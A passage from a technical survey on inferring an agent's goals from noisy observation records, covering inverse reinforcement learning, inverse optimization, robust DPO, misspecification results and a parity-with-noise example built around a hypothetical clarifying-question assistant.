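The analyst needs about 1,500 clean rows to estimate the assistant's 82 percent with a typical error of one percentage point. The number rises to 2,100 at a noise rate of 5 percent, 5,900 at 20 percent and 249,000 at 45 percent.

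Noise increases the amount of data needed more for rare actions, because false entries outnumber the real ones. If an assistant asks a question 1 percent of the time and 5 percent of entries are wrong, 5.9 percent of rows will show a question, and about five out of six of those will be mistakes. For an action the assistant takes once in a thousand times, the analyst needs about 60 times as many rows at 5 percent noise as with clean data. In general, to estimate a small probability p to within a tenth of its value, the number of rows needed grows like 1/p with clean data and like 1/p² with the noise rate fixed.

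The direction of the errors also matters. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes a version of randomized response with unequal error rates. Let π₁ be the probability that the program records "ask" when the assistant asks, and π₀ the probability that it records "ask" when the assistant answers. The correction becomes p = (q − π₀)/(π₁ − π₀), and the estimate gets more accurate as the gap between π₁ and π₀ widens. But two programs with the same gap can need very different amounts of data. Suppose one program misses a tenth of the questions and records a tenth of the answers as questions, while another misses a fifth of the questions but never records an answer as a question. Both have a gap of 0.8. If the assistant asks once in a thousand times, the first program needs about 140 times as much data as error-free recording would, and the second needs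 only 1.25 times as much. False alarms are therefore a much bigger concern than misses when the behavior is rare.

For an agent that always takes the best action, one error-free record shows what it does in a given situation. When records contain errors, the analyst can take a majority vote over repeated visits to that situation. Keeping the vote's error rate below 1 percent requires 3 records at a noise rate of 5 percent, 13 at 20 percent and about 540 at 45 percent.

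For channels with more than two outcomes, Pastore and Gastpar (2018), in *Locally Differentially-Private Randomized Response for Discrete Distribution Learning*, derive the factor by which a large sample must grow to match the accuracy of an unaltered record. van Rooyen and Williamson prove a more general guarantee for any learning task with a bounded loss (the penalty for wrong answers). A reconstructible channel changes the constants in their guarantee, but the error still shrinks with the square root of the sample size. They propose choosing which data to buy by ranking each source by its price multiplied by the square of its error factor. By the same logic, automatically sorted rows with 20 percent errors are a better purchase than hand-checked rows for estimating the assistant's 82 percent, as long as they cost less than a quarter as much per row.

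Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, find the same dependence on the noise rate in a model with many parameters. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of replies that people have labeled better and worse. Ordinary training minimizes a loss L, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the labeled preference. If a known fraction ε of the labels are reversed, Chowdhury and colleagues replace L with

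[(1 − ε) × L(label as recorded) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the model gives a true preference a probability of 73 percent, so that the loss with a correct label is 0.31. If 20 percent of labels are wrong (ε = 0.2), the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is wrong. These average to 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 ≈ 0.31, the same as with clean labels. The distance between the trained policy and the best one is provably at most of order √(d/N)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and N the number of labeled pairs. Keeping that bound fixed as noise increases takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as clean labels would, just as it does for a single two-way choice. The proof assumes that the policy has a simple form and that the replies cover the relevant features well. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness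 data, the corrected method withstood added label noise better than ordinary DPO.

As long as the errors affect only the recorded actions and η is fixed, these multipliers do not depend on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Even a hundredfold increase in the data needed therefore does not make the problem qualitatively harder in the sense defined earlier. This conclusion applies only to the amount of data, not to whether an observer can find the goal in reasonable computing time.

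### Where the cost explodes

The extra data needed stays modest only if the analyst can correct one entry at a time. For a whole sequence of T choices with independent errors, the channel's probabilities are products of the probabilities for each step, so the magnification of random error also multiplies across steps. In the worst case it reaches (1 − 2η)^(−T), and the analyst needs (1 − 2η)^(−2T) times as much data. With T = 50 and η = 5 percent, random error grows 194-fold and the data needed about 38,000-fold.

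Only some questions about a sequence require this much extra data. Suppose the analyst wants to know how often the assistant asks an odd number of questions in a 50-step conversation. A single wrong entry turns odd into even, and if 5 percent of entries are wrong, the record gives the right answer in only 50.3 percent of conversations, barely better than a coin flip. The average number of questions is much easier to estimate. If the record shows 30 per conversation, the true average is (30 − 50 × 0.05)/0.9 ≈ 30.6, and estimating it takes about as much extra data as it would for a single choice.

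An analyst using IRL usually has to answer only the easier kind of question. In an MDP, the total reward is a sum over steps and the policy depends only on the current situation, so the analyst needs to know only how often each action occurs in each situation. Those frequencies are not enough if the agent's choices depend in complicated ways on its whole history.

The number of samples needed can also multiply across features when the program records the situation incorrectly instead of the action. Suppose each of n yes-or-no features is equally likely to be present or absent, and the program gets each one wrong 5 percent of the time. One assistant asks when an even number of features are present, and another when an odd number are. A single error-free sample distinguishes them. With errors in the features, the analyst needs tens of thousands of samples at n = 50 and over a billion at n =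 100. This growth is exponential in n, so even known noise can make inference qualitatively harder just by increasing the amount of data needed. The increase is this large only when the policy depends on many features at once. For a policy that depends on three known features, the analyst needs about twice as many samples as without noise.

Continuous measurements bring a related difficulty. A sensor may report a robot's position plus a random error that follows a bell curve of known width. Recovering the distribution of true positions from the blurred ones is called *deconvolution*. The blur is reversible in principle, so the distribution is identifiable, but fine detail fades extremely fast. Halving the spacing of a ripple in the distribution quadruples the number of powers of ten by which the blur reduces its height. For a smooth distribution with two derivatives, the error of the best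 possible estimate shrinks only like 1 over the logarithm of the sample size, so going from a thousand records to a million only halves it. The analyst can avoid this problem by estimating something coarser, such as the robot's average position or which of five possible patrol routes it follows.

### Algorithms that treat the true behavior as hidden

Arora and Doshi extend their definition of IRL to records in which some situations and actions are missing or wrong. Methods for this problem usually treat the true sequence as hidden data and search for a reward function that makes the noisy record likely, instead of inverting a matrix. This rules out impossible answers such as negative probabilities and lets the observer use knowledge of how one situation leads to another.

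It also lets the observer use the step-by-step structure. With ten possible combinations of situation and action, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 steps. The forward-backward algorithm, a standard technique, accounts for all of them with roughly 10,000 multiplications by carrying running totals from each step to the next.

The early methods came from robotics, where sensor noise was hard to ignore. Shahryari and Doshi, whose intruder listens to a patrol robot, used *expectation-maximization*, which alternates between two steps. Starting from a guess at the robot's reward function, the program first estimates which sequences of positions and movements are likely given the sounds, and how often, on average, the robot turns around or moves forward in them. It then adjusts the reward function to match those averages, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Listing every sequence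 would take too long, so the program samples them, redrawing one position or movement at a time based on those before and after it. Using whole sequences helps it interpret a sound that could have come from either end of a corridor, because the robot can't jump from one end to the other. The procedure can still settle on a reward function that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

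Shahryari and Doshi compared expectation-maximization with a simpler method that picks the likeliest position and movement for each sound separately, then treats those picks as certain. In simulations with a patrolling drone and a patrolling robot, expectation-maximization outperformed the simpler method as they added more noise to the sound. They also ran physical trials in which one small robot had 30 minutes to learn another's route and reach a goal without being seen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with expectation-maximization, 4 of 10 with the simpler method and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. Learning the route clearly worked better than random timing. The difference between 7 and 4 is weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, expectation-maximization would still lead by at least that much almost a fifth of the time.

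*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* uses a Bayesian method to find the most probable reward function, given a prior and the record. The method adds up the probabilities of everything that might have happened in the hidden parts of the record. The observer knows the channel in advance and assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational.

Its first test is a simulation in which a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid of 16 squares. A hidden tunnel connects the goal to a neighboring square, and the drone's sensors sometimes place the fugitive on the wrong side of it. In one set of runs, the noise ranged from 20 to 45 percent and nothing was hidden. In another, trees hid 10 to 40 percent of the record, with noise at either 0 or 30 percent. Loss was measured as how much less reward the learned policy earned than the fugitive's own. It grew with noise and with missing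 data, but less steeply than for an expectation-maximization method that used the same channel. Because every run used ten trajectories, the results show how much accuracy noise removes, but not how much more data would restore it. The noise was also milder than the percentages suggest, since it affected only one pair of squares.

The second test is the onion-sorting robot, which learned from 12 recordings of a person at work. The robot misperceived about 30 percent of what it saw, and people walking past the camera hid about four situations per recording. It then sorted 50 imitation onions:

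| Method | Blemished onions binned | Good onions binned by mistake | Blemished onions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Expectation-maximization | 16 | 10 | 9 |

The Bayesian method also learned more than ten times faster. Both methods accounted for the noise, so the gap between them reflects how well each handled the hidden data, not how much an observer gains by modeling the noise.

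Another kind of error comes from sources other than the agent. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) simulates an agent on a grid of 25 squares. At every step, the observer receives 40 readings, some from the agent and some from unrelated objects. When the observer knew what readings each source tends to produce, the paper's method performed very well with up to six such objects, even though only about one reading in seven then came from the agent. A method that attributed every reading to the agent quickly became inaccurate as the number of objects grew. Repetition helps here because five or six of the 40 readings at each step still come from the agent.

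More recent work uses *adversarial IRL*, which trains two neural networks against each other. One produces behavior, the other learns to distinguish it from the demonstrations, and the reward function comes from the second network. The standard version assumes the demonstrations were observed without noise. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) compares it with a method that estimates the channel from the data instead of assuming it. On another onion-sorting task, both methods put nine onions in the bin, of which eight were blemished with the estimated channel and five with adversarial IRL.

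*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations* (Shrestha, 2025) confirmed that noise in the demonstrations harms adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and tried to make the method more robust. The thesis recasts the problem as finding the reward function under which the noisy observations are most likely, and combines adversarial IRL with two existing techniques for learning hidden representations in sequential tasks. In four standard simulated environments from OpenAI Gym, the modified versions learned the reward function well despite the noise, but were less effective at reproducing the expert's behavior. A learner that has largely recovered the goal from noisy observations may therefore still be worse at acting on it.

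## When the noise is unknown or wrongly modeled

An analyst who doesn't know the noise rate can explain a surprising row as either an unusual choice by the assistant or an ordinary choice that the program recorded wrongly. Suppose the assistant chooses between two options, A and B, and 74 percent of the rows show A. Let Δ be the value of A minus the value of B. If the assistant is Boltzmann-rational and the record contains no errors, βΔ is ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05. If 10 percent of the entries are wrong, the channel formula gives a true rate of 80 percent, and βΔ is ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39. Both accounts imply that 74 percent of the rows will show A, so recording more choices between A and B would not favor either.

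Any noise rate up to 26 percent fits the data. With no noise, βΔ is 1.05. It rises without limit as the noise rate approaches 26 percent, where the assistant always picks A and every recorded B is a mistake. Other choices that the same program recorded can narrow the range of possible noise rates. If 97 percent of the rows for another pair show the same option, the noise rate can't be above 3 percent, so βΔ for A and B must lie between 1.05 and 1.13.

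### Adding a third option

Now suppose the assistant also chooses between B and C, and 74 percent of those rows show B. The competing accounts make different predictions about A against C:

| Assumed noise rate | True rate of choosing A over B | βΔ | Predicted record of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 | 89% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 | 85% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 | 79% |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 | 75% |

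The predictions differ because value gaps add up but recording errors do not. A is better than C by twice the gap between A and B. As the gap grows, A's share approaches 100 percent in an error-free record, but only 1 − η when the noise rate is fixed at η. Telling 89 percent from 85 percent with about a one in forty chance of a wrong conclusion takes roughly 2,300 rows for each of the three pairs, because the analyst must also estimate the two 74 percent shares.

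The method needs several assumptions:

- Each option has a single value, whatever the alternative is.
- β is the same for all three pairs.
- The noise rate is below 50 percent and is the same for all three pairs and in both directions.
- The assistant follows the Boltzmann formula exactly.

The last assumption is the most fragile. It requires the random shocks to each option's value to follow a particular distribution. If they follow a Cauchy distribution instead, which produces very large values more often, an assistant that picks A over B and B over C 74 percent of the time will pick A over C 84 percent of the time. An analyst using the Boltzmann formula would infer a noise rate of about 12 percent, even though the record contained no errors.

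Lapses of attention cause the same confusion. Suppose the assistant picks at random in a fifth of cases and otherwise chooses A 80 percent of the time. It will choose A in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74 percent of cases. For every pair of options, an error-free record of its choices will match the record of an assistant with the same preferences and no lapses, but with 10 percent recording errors. A third option can therefore distinguish randomness that depends on the stakes from randomness that doesn't, but it can't show whether randomness that doesn't depend on the stakes comes from the agent or the recorder. A second, independent recording of the same choices can show this, because two programs that each make 10 percent errors will disagree on about 18 percent of the rows, while two accurate programs will agree on every row, including the lapses.

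### What a wrong noise rate does to the inferred goal

Sometimes the analyst can get the noise rate wrong without much harm. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, a method based on Boltzmann rationality will find a reward function with the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If each of two actions is mistaken for the other at the same rate, and that rate is below 50 percent, the more frequent action will still appear more frequent. An analyst who ignores these errors will therefore still learn what the agent would ideally do.

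Conclusions about trade-offs are less secure. Skalse and Abate also asked when the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, not just the best ones, and found that the Boltzmann model ensures this only if nothing but its value of β is wrong. A wrong β multiplies every reward by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Ignoring the noise rate shrinks large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. With 10 percent errors, a gap of 1.39 (in units of 1/β) looks like 1.05, and a gap of 4 looks like 2.05. The larger gap is worth almost three of the smaller ones, but the analyst will conclude that it is worth slightly less than two, and will wrongly predict that the assistant would refuse to give up two of the smaller gains for one of the larger.

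The problem is worse for an analyst who assumes a perfect optimizer. If the assistant asks for clarification in 95 percent of the rows with an ambiguous request and answers in the other 5 percent, this analyst must conclude that asking and answering are equally good, because every row is supposed to show an optimal choice. Skalse and Abate proved that the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. Taking the majority choice over repeated visits to the same state solves the problem for random errors, but an analyst who does this no longer treats the record as exact.

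Unequal error rates can reverse even the inferred optimal policy. If the assistant asks a question 55 percent of the time and the program records a fifth of those questions as answers, only 44 percent of rows will show a question, and the assistant will seem to prefer answering.

### Estimators that converge to the wrong goal

More data can also fail to help because the method of analysis measures the wrong thing. *Inverse optimization* is a close relative of IRL in which the agent solves one optimization problem at a time, usually by choosing numbers such as quantities or temperatures. The observer sees a signal u that the agent responds to, such as the weather, and a noisy measurement y of the agent's choice x, and tries to infer the parameters θ of the agent's objective. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) proved that two established methods, one by Keshavarz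 and colleagues and one by Bertsimas and colleagues, can converge to the wrong θ as the data grow without limit.

In their counterexample, the agent picks a number x between 0 and 10 to minimize x² − (θ + u)x. Without the upper limit, its best choice would be (θ + u)/2. The true θ is 10, and u is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The agent therefore picks 5 when u is 0. When u is 20, its best choice would be 15, but the limit holds it to 10. The instrument reads 1 too high or 1 too low, equally often, so the readings are 4 and 6 for u = 0, and 9 and 11 for u = 20. With unlimited data, the method of Bertsimas and colleagues gives θ ≈ 9.84, and that of Keshavarz and colleagues gives 6.59.

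Both methods look for the θ that makes the recorded choices as close to optimal as possible, and the reading of 9 misleads them. For 9 to be exactly optimal when u is 20, θ would have to be −2, so the methods treat the reading as evidence for a low θ, and the higher the candidate θ, the more the reading counts against it. But the readings for u = 20 contain no information about θ, because any agent with a θ of zero or more would choose 10. If the analyst dropped them, both methods would give the right answer of 10. Aswani and colleagues explain the general problem this way: noise moves the recorded choice, while the older methods measure how much worse that choice would be for the agent. The size of the move and the size of the loss can differ greatly when a constraint stops the agent from going further.

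Their own estimator picks the θ whose predicted choices lie closest to the recorded ones, using squared distance. In the example, a reading of 9 or 11 is 1 away from the predicted 10 for every allowed θ, so it has no influence. They prove that the estimate converges to the true θ under conditions that include these:

- The model of the agent is correct, and its constraints keep its choices within fixed bounds.
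- Any wrong θ would lead to different choices for signals that occur with positive probability.
- The measurement errors average zero, have finite variance and don't depend on the signal or the true choice.

The analyst does not need to know how large the errors are.

They also tried the methods on thermostat settings from a campus building in Berkeley, using a simple model that weighed comfort against energy use. With 10 training records, their method's mean squared prediction error was 1.37 (in squared degrees Fahrenheit), against 2.24 and 2.30 for the older methods. With 1,000 records, their method's error was 1.31, and the older methods had barely improved, to 2.22 and 2.21. Nobody knew the occupants' true preferences, so the test could check the methods' predictions but not whether any of them found the right goal.

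Flipped yes-or-no entries violate the condition on errors. If 1 stands for asking and 0 for answering, an error can only lower a 1 or raise a 0, so it depends on the true choice. A related rule, choosing the candidate policy that disagrees with the fewest rows, still works for a perfect optimizer. With enough data, it gives the right policy at any noise rate below 50 percent, even if the rate is unknown. For an agent that acts partly at random, the rule shows which action is more likely but not by how much.

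### The computing cost of the right estimator

The older methods have one big advantage in that they run quickly. Without noise, they solve the inverse problem in polynomial time. Aswani and colleagues proved that their own formulation is NP-hard, so most computer scientists would expect that no fast method can solve every case of it.

The theorem shows that fitting a goal to arbitrarily bad data is hard, but it leaves open whether a few percent of random errors are enough to make inference qualitatively harder. The proof starts from a known hard problem about three-way tables of numbers. Suppose the signal is a position (i, j, k) in such a table, and the agent's best choice there is the product aᵢ × bⱼ × cₖ, where the lists a, b and c are the unknown parameters. If the table contains exact products and no zeros, the observer can work out the lists, up to their scale, from one row, one column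 and one stack. If the entries are arbitrary numbers, finding the best-fitting lists is NP-hard. Entries in the hard tables can deviate from the products in any pattern, whereas a faulty instrument makes random errors that don't depend on the position.

Aswani and colleagues offer two ways around the hardness. The first tries a fine grid of values for θ and solves an easy problem for each. This takes time exponential in the number of parameters, so it is practical only up to about five parameters. The second smooths the record by replacing each measured choice with an average of the choices measured at similar signals, then fits θ to the smoothed choices. It takes polynomial time, but it requires the agent's objective to be a weighted sum of known terms and to have a single best choice that varies smoothly with the signal. In a simulation with 100 parameters and 1,000 records, the second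 method's average error in θ was 2.7, against 17.8 and 8.2 for the older methods.

The smoothing method performs much better than its theoretical guarantee. With n records and signals of m numbers each, the guaranteed upper limit on the error of the smoothed choices shrinks like n to the power −1/(18m). Even at m = 1, halving this limit takes about 260,000 times as much data. The simulation suggests that the limit is very pessimistic, but it means that a polynomial running time alone proves little about how much data the method needs.

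### Planning for the worst noise within a limit

An analyst who can't determine the noise rate may still be able to put a limit on it. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents a method based on such a limit. The method, called *distributionally robust* optimization, picks the θ with the best worst-case performance across all probability distributions of signals and choices within a certain distance of the recorded one.

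The method measures distance by the Wasserstein metric, which in its simplest form is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. If changing "ask" to "answer" counts as a distance of 1, a noise rate of 5 percent shifts the distribution by at most 0.05. The method's guarantee requires a search radius of at least ε₀ + ε_N, where ε₀ is the known limit on the noise and ε_N allows for sampling variation. With a radius that large, the method gives an upper bound on the average loss for future error-free choices, at the confidence level the analyst chose.

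Collecting more data reduces ε_N, though slowly if each record contains many numbers. With ten numbers per record and the simplest metric, the guarantee requires about a thousand times as much data to halve ε_N. More data does not reduce ε₀, so a robust analyst with a million rows and a noise limit of 10 percent still gets a range instead of a single answer. For the record that shows A in 74 percent of rows, an error rate of up to 10 percent, the same in both directions, leaves βΔ between 1.05 and 1.39.

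The method is fast because it uses a *suboptimality loss*, the amount by which the recorded choice falls short of the best one under the candidate θ, instead of the distance between predicted and recorded choices. With this loss, the worst-case problem can be solved efficiently for objectives that are linear in the agent's choices. If the objective curves upward strongly enough around its minimum, a small suboptimality loss guarantees accurate predictions. In simulations, the robust method often predicted better than both the approach of Bertsimas and colleagues and that of Aswani and colleagues.

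But a suboptimality loss has the weakness that the thermostat paper identified. In the example with a true θ of 10, suppose the analyst discards the readings of 11 as impossible. Minimizing the average suboptimality of the remaining readings, without the robust adjustment, gives θ = 9 no matter how much data there is. The robust method's guarantee is about how well the inferred objective performs, and a wrong θ can perform well enough to satisfy it.

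Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also consider agents with *bounded rationality*, which accept any choice within δ of the best. They note that an observer may mistake this behavior for measurement noise, or the reverse. The mistake affects predictions, because the observer should filter out measurement errors, which the agent never chose, but should expect an imperfect agent to keep making imperfect choices. The observer can estimate δ and θ together from the record, but only if there is no measurement noise and the true objective is among the candidates.

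### Opposite goals with nearly identical behavior

How wrong can an inferred goal be if the analyst's picture of the agent's behavior is only slightly wrong? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give a discouraging answer. They call a planner, the rule that turns rewards into a policy, a *behavioral model*. The analyst assumes a model f, the data come from a different model g, and the analyst settles on a reward function that would produce the observed policy if f were correct. With d for the distance between two reward functions, f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if

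1. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε
2. whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce
4. f and g differ for at least one reward function.

The first condition, which matters most, requires the inferred reward to be close to the true one even though the analyst used the wrong model.

The paper compares reward functions using the *STARC* distance. Unlike direct subtraction, this distance ignores shaping and changes of units, which alter the numbers without altering the goal. For each reward function, the paper considers all the versions that differ only by potential shaping or by moving reward between possible next situations without changing the average. It picks the smallest version and scales it to length 1, then takes half the ordinary distance between the two results. The STARC distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all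 policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and usually around 0.5 when they are unrelated.

Skalse and Abate then ask what happens if g always produces a policy within δ of the one f would produce. This covers any small error in the observed policy, including sampling variation in a finite record. They prove that f is ε-robust to all such changes if and only if it is *ε/δ-separating*, meaning that reward functions more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. Their main negative result is that no continuous behavioral model has this property for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. Boltzmann rationality is continuous, so it lacks the property too.

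Two nearly indifferent assistants illustrate why. One slightly prefers asking, with βΔ = 0.02, and asks 50.5 percent of the time. The other slightly prefers answering, with βΔ = −0.02, and asks 49.5 percent of the time. Their choice rates differ by only one percentage point, although their goals are opposites, at the maximum distance of 1. Weakening both preferences further brings the rates arbitrarily close together but leaves the distance between the goals at 1.

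If the records are accurate, an analyst needs about 38,000 choices to tell these assistants apart with an error rate of one in forty. A known noise rate of 10 percent raises that to about 60,000. An unknown error in one direction is far more damaging because collecting more data doesn't correct it. If the program records 2 percent of answers as questions and makes no other mistakes, the assistant that prefers answering will appear to ask 50.5 percent of the time, the same rate that an accurate record would show for the assistant with the opposite goal.

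### Does this matter for agents with strong preferences?

An agent whose choices are almost coin flips arguably barely has a goal, and confusing a 50.5 percent chance of a choice with a 49.5 percent chance does little harm if the analyst only wants to predict that agent. But if the analyst trains a new, more capable system on the inferred reward, that system may consistently pursue the opposite of the agent's goal.

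Skalse and Abate show that considering only reward functions above some minimum size does not exclude the problem, because a reward function can be large and still contain hardly any preference. Potential shaping can add large numbers to the rewards of both near-indifferent assistants without changing what either does. The analyst therefore has to set the minimum after removing the shaping. If what remains has both a minimum and a maximum size, a small enough error in a Boltzmann policy guarantees a small error in the reward, since each policy then fits only one reward function. How small the policy error has to be depends on the environment and on those limits.

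When a preference is strong, noise is much less likely to reverse its apparent direction. If an assistant asks only 5 percent of the time, the program would have to misfile over 47 percent of its answers as questions before it appeared to ask more often than not. But the strength of the preference becomes harder to measure. A Boltzmann-rational assistant takes the worse of two actions about once in 22,000 choices if βΔ is 10, and about once in 485 million if it is 20. A noise rate of 1 percent is so much higher than both rates that it hides the difference between them. If 99 percent of rows show the preferred action, βΔ is about 4.6 if the record is perfect and could be infinite if 1 percent of the entries are wrong. The analyst then knows what the assistant wants in each situation but very little about what it would give up to get it. Evidence about trade-offs has to come from choices that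 the assistant finds close, where small errors matter most.

The paper also shows that the standard models aren't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the analyst is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about the probabilities of what happens after each action. Observation noise can cause the second mistake, because an analyst who estimates those probabilities from a record with misfiled situations will get them slightly wrong.

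Skalse and Abate illustrate the second result with an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move with a rightward part, and another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for each diagonal slip. Both give 1 on average for trying to go right. If the rules for the other directions match, the agent behaves identically under both on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, it would go right under the first and left under the second.

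The smaller the analyst's mistake, the more extreme the goals have to be for it to matter as much as it does in this example. If only one step in a hundred slipped, the second reward function would have to give 199 for each slip to keep the same average, and few people would consider such a goal plausible. The 2024 paper's definitions are deliberately about worst cases, so a single strange pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail. Its appendix describes a less strict version. If the true reward function probably belongs to some restricted set, such as simple reward functions, and the analyst's method also picks from that set, then robustness within the set is enough for a probably accurate answer. The analyst then has to justify the choice of set. Ordinary goals can contain large terms that almost cancel, as when someone accepts a large loss now for a slightly larger gain later,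 and excluding them would exclude much of what people call planning.

### Errors that look like preferences

For goal inference, it often matters more whether the error rate varies with the circumstances than how high it is. Errors that occur at the same rate everywhere shrink a difference between two choice rates but can't create one. Suppose the assistant asks 30 percent of the time when a file is private and 40 percent of the time when it is shared. If 5 percent of entries are wrong in both cases, the record will show 32 and 41 percent.

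*Systematic* errors can. Suppose the assistant asks 30 percent of the time for both kinds of file, but tends to end its answers about shared files with a courtesy such as "Shall I tell the others?" If the program mistakes a tenth of those answers for clarifying questions, the record will show 37 percent for shared files and 30 percent for private ones. The analyst will infer that the assistant is more cautious when other people are involved, and every additional row will make that conclusion look more certain. (Automated graders of language model output can make errors like this.)

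Later events often reveal a recording error. If the log shows an answer, but the user's next message explains which sheet they meant, the assistant must have asked. For the assistant that asks about ambiguous requests 82 percent of the time, a noise rate of 5 percent means that about 19 percent of the rows marked "answer" are really questions. If users always reply to questions and the program records the replies accurately, the analyst can count these contradictions and estimate the noise rate without a second recorder. Lapses and biases in the assistant produce no such contradictions, because the conversation continues from what the assistant actually did.

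The agent's later behavior helps to separate a slip from a mistaken plan. An assistant that accidentally answers instead of asking a question may correct itself at the next opportunity. One that wrongly believes users dislike questions will keep guessing and correct its guesses only when users complain. Over many conversations, slips will be scattered, while the mistaken belief will repeatedly produce this pattern. But an assistant that places a low value on questions could leave much the same record as one with the mistaken belief. This is a mild form of the problem that different combinations of planner and reward function can produce the same behavior, and solving it takes knowledge from outside the record. Telling the assistant that a particular user welcomes questions would help distinguish the two, since this should change its behavior if the cause is a belief and have less effect if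 the cause is a preference.

Human behavior has many regularities of this sort. Someone who cares about a report may still put it off until the last day. A consistent planner who dislikes writing would either start at once or never start, so an analyst who assumes consistent planning will treat each day of delay as evidence that the report doesn't matter. Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst's list of features also inevitably omits some things the agent cared about. The list of available actions can be wrong too. If the assistant's interface had no way to refuse a request, an analyst who thinks it did will infer a strong aversion to refusing. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues that found mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of human behavior reduced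 the error.

An analyst can predict most of an agent's behavior correctly and still be wrong about its goal. For example, an assistant might run 99 tedious checks so that it can publish a file at step 100. An analyst who concludes that it likes running checks will predict 99 of the 100 steps correctly, and may dismiss the last as a recording error if they expect about 1 percent of steps to be misrecorded. That is a reasonable guess after a single run. Over 50 runs, however, random recording errors would fall on different steps, while the analyst's prediction would fail at step 100 every time. Checking where the errors fall can therefore expose a mistake about the goal even when the overall error rate matches the expected noise.

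## A goal that a few percent of errors can hide

For some goals, a few percent of random errors seem to turn an easy inference problem into one that no known method solves in a reasonable time. Yet random errors at a known, low rate are about the mildest kind of observation noise. An analyst can correct choice rates for them, and the NP-hardness result of Aswani and colleagues, which concerns arbitrarily bad data, does not cover them. The example here illustrates the problem by restating a standard one, learning parity with noise (LPN), in terms of goals. Nobody has found such a goal in a real system.

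### A reward for odd and even

Suppose n yes-or-no features describe each situation, so that a string x of n bits represents it, with a 1 for every feature that is present. The agent can choose action 0 or action 1. Its goal depends on a hidden subset s of the features. When an odd number of the features in s are present, action 1 earns a reward of 1. When the number is even, action 0 does. The other action earns nothing. In symbols,

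R(x, a) = 1 if a = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ (mod 2), and 0 otherwise

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. "Mod 2" means that only the *parity* of the sum matters, so an odd sum counts as 1 and an even sum counts as 0.

After each choice, a new situation arrives at random, with each feature present half the time regardless of what the agent did. The agent therefore never needs to plan ahead, and a perfect optimizer always takes the rewarded action. The observer knows all of this except which of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of features the agent cares about, so ambiguities such as potential shaping do not arise.

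The assistant from the earlier examples could have a goal like this. Its four features were an ambiguous request, a hurried user, a shared file and a mistake that could be undone. Suppose action 1 is asking and the hidden subset contains every feature except the hurry. The goal then calls for asking when the request is ambiguous. If the file is also shared, it calls for answering, and if a mistake could be undone as well, it calls for asking.

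### Four clean records and one wrong one

Four correctly recorded choices are enough to find this subset. Each gives one equation:

| Record | Ambiguous | Hurry | Shared | Can undo | Action | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ask (1) | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ask (1) | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | answer (0) | s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | answer (0) | s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

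*Gaussian elimination* solves such a system by adding equations together to remove unknowns. Adding A and D leaves s₄ = 1, because anything added to itself is 0 here, so s₁ and s₂ cancel. Then C gives s₃ = 1, B gives s₂ = 0 and A gives s₁ = 1, which is the right subset. With n features, the method needs about n³ steps and n records, none of which is a sum of others. Both numbers are polynomial in n.

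Suppose the program misfiles record A as "answer". Adding A and D gives s₄ = 0. Then C gives s₃ = 0, B gives s₂ = 1 and A gives s₁ = 1. One wrong entry has changed three of the four bits. The inferred goal fits all four records, but it predicts the assistant's real choice in only 8 of the 16 possible situations, no better than a coin flip.

A fifth record helps only a little. Suppose it correctly shows the assistant asking in situation E, where all four features are present. The features in E are those of A and C combined, so the actions in A and C should add up to the action in E, but the records show 0 for A, 0 for C and 1 for E. The analyst now knows that there is an error in A, C or E, but not which record is wrong, and three subsets each fit four of the five records. If the error had been in B or D, the records would not have contradicted each other.

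### Enough data but not enough time

With more records, the right subset stands out. It disagrees with about 5 percent of them, while every other subset disagrees with about half. An analyst who counts the disagreements for every subset and keeps the one with the fewest will therefore find the goal, and this takes surprisingly little data. A clean record of a two-way choice can carry one bit of information. With a noise rate of η it carries at most

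1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

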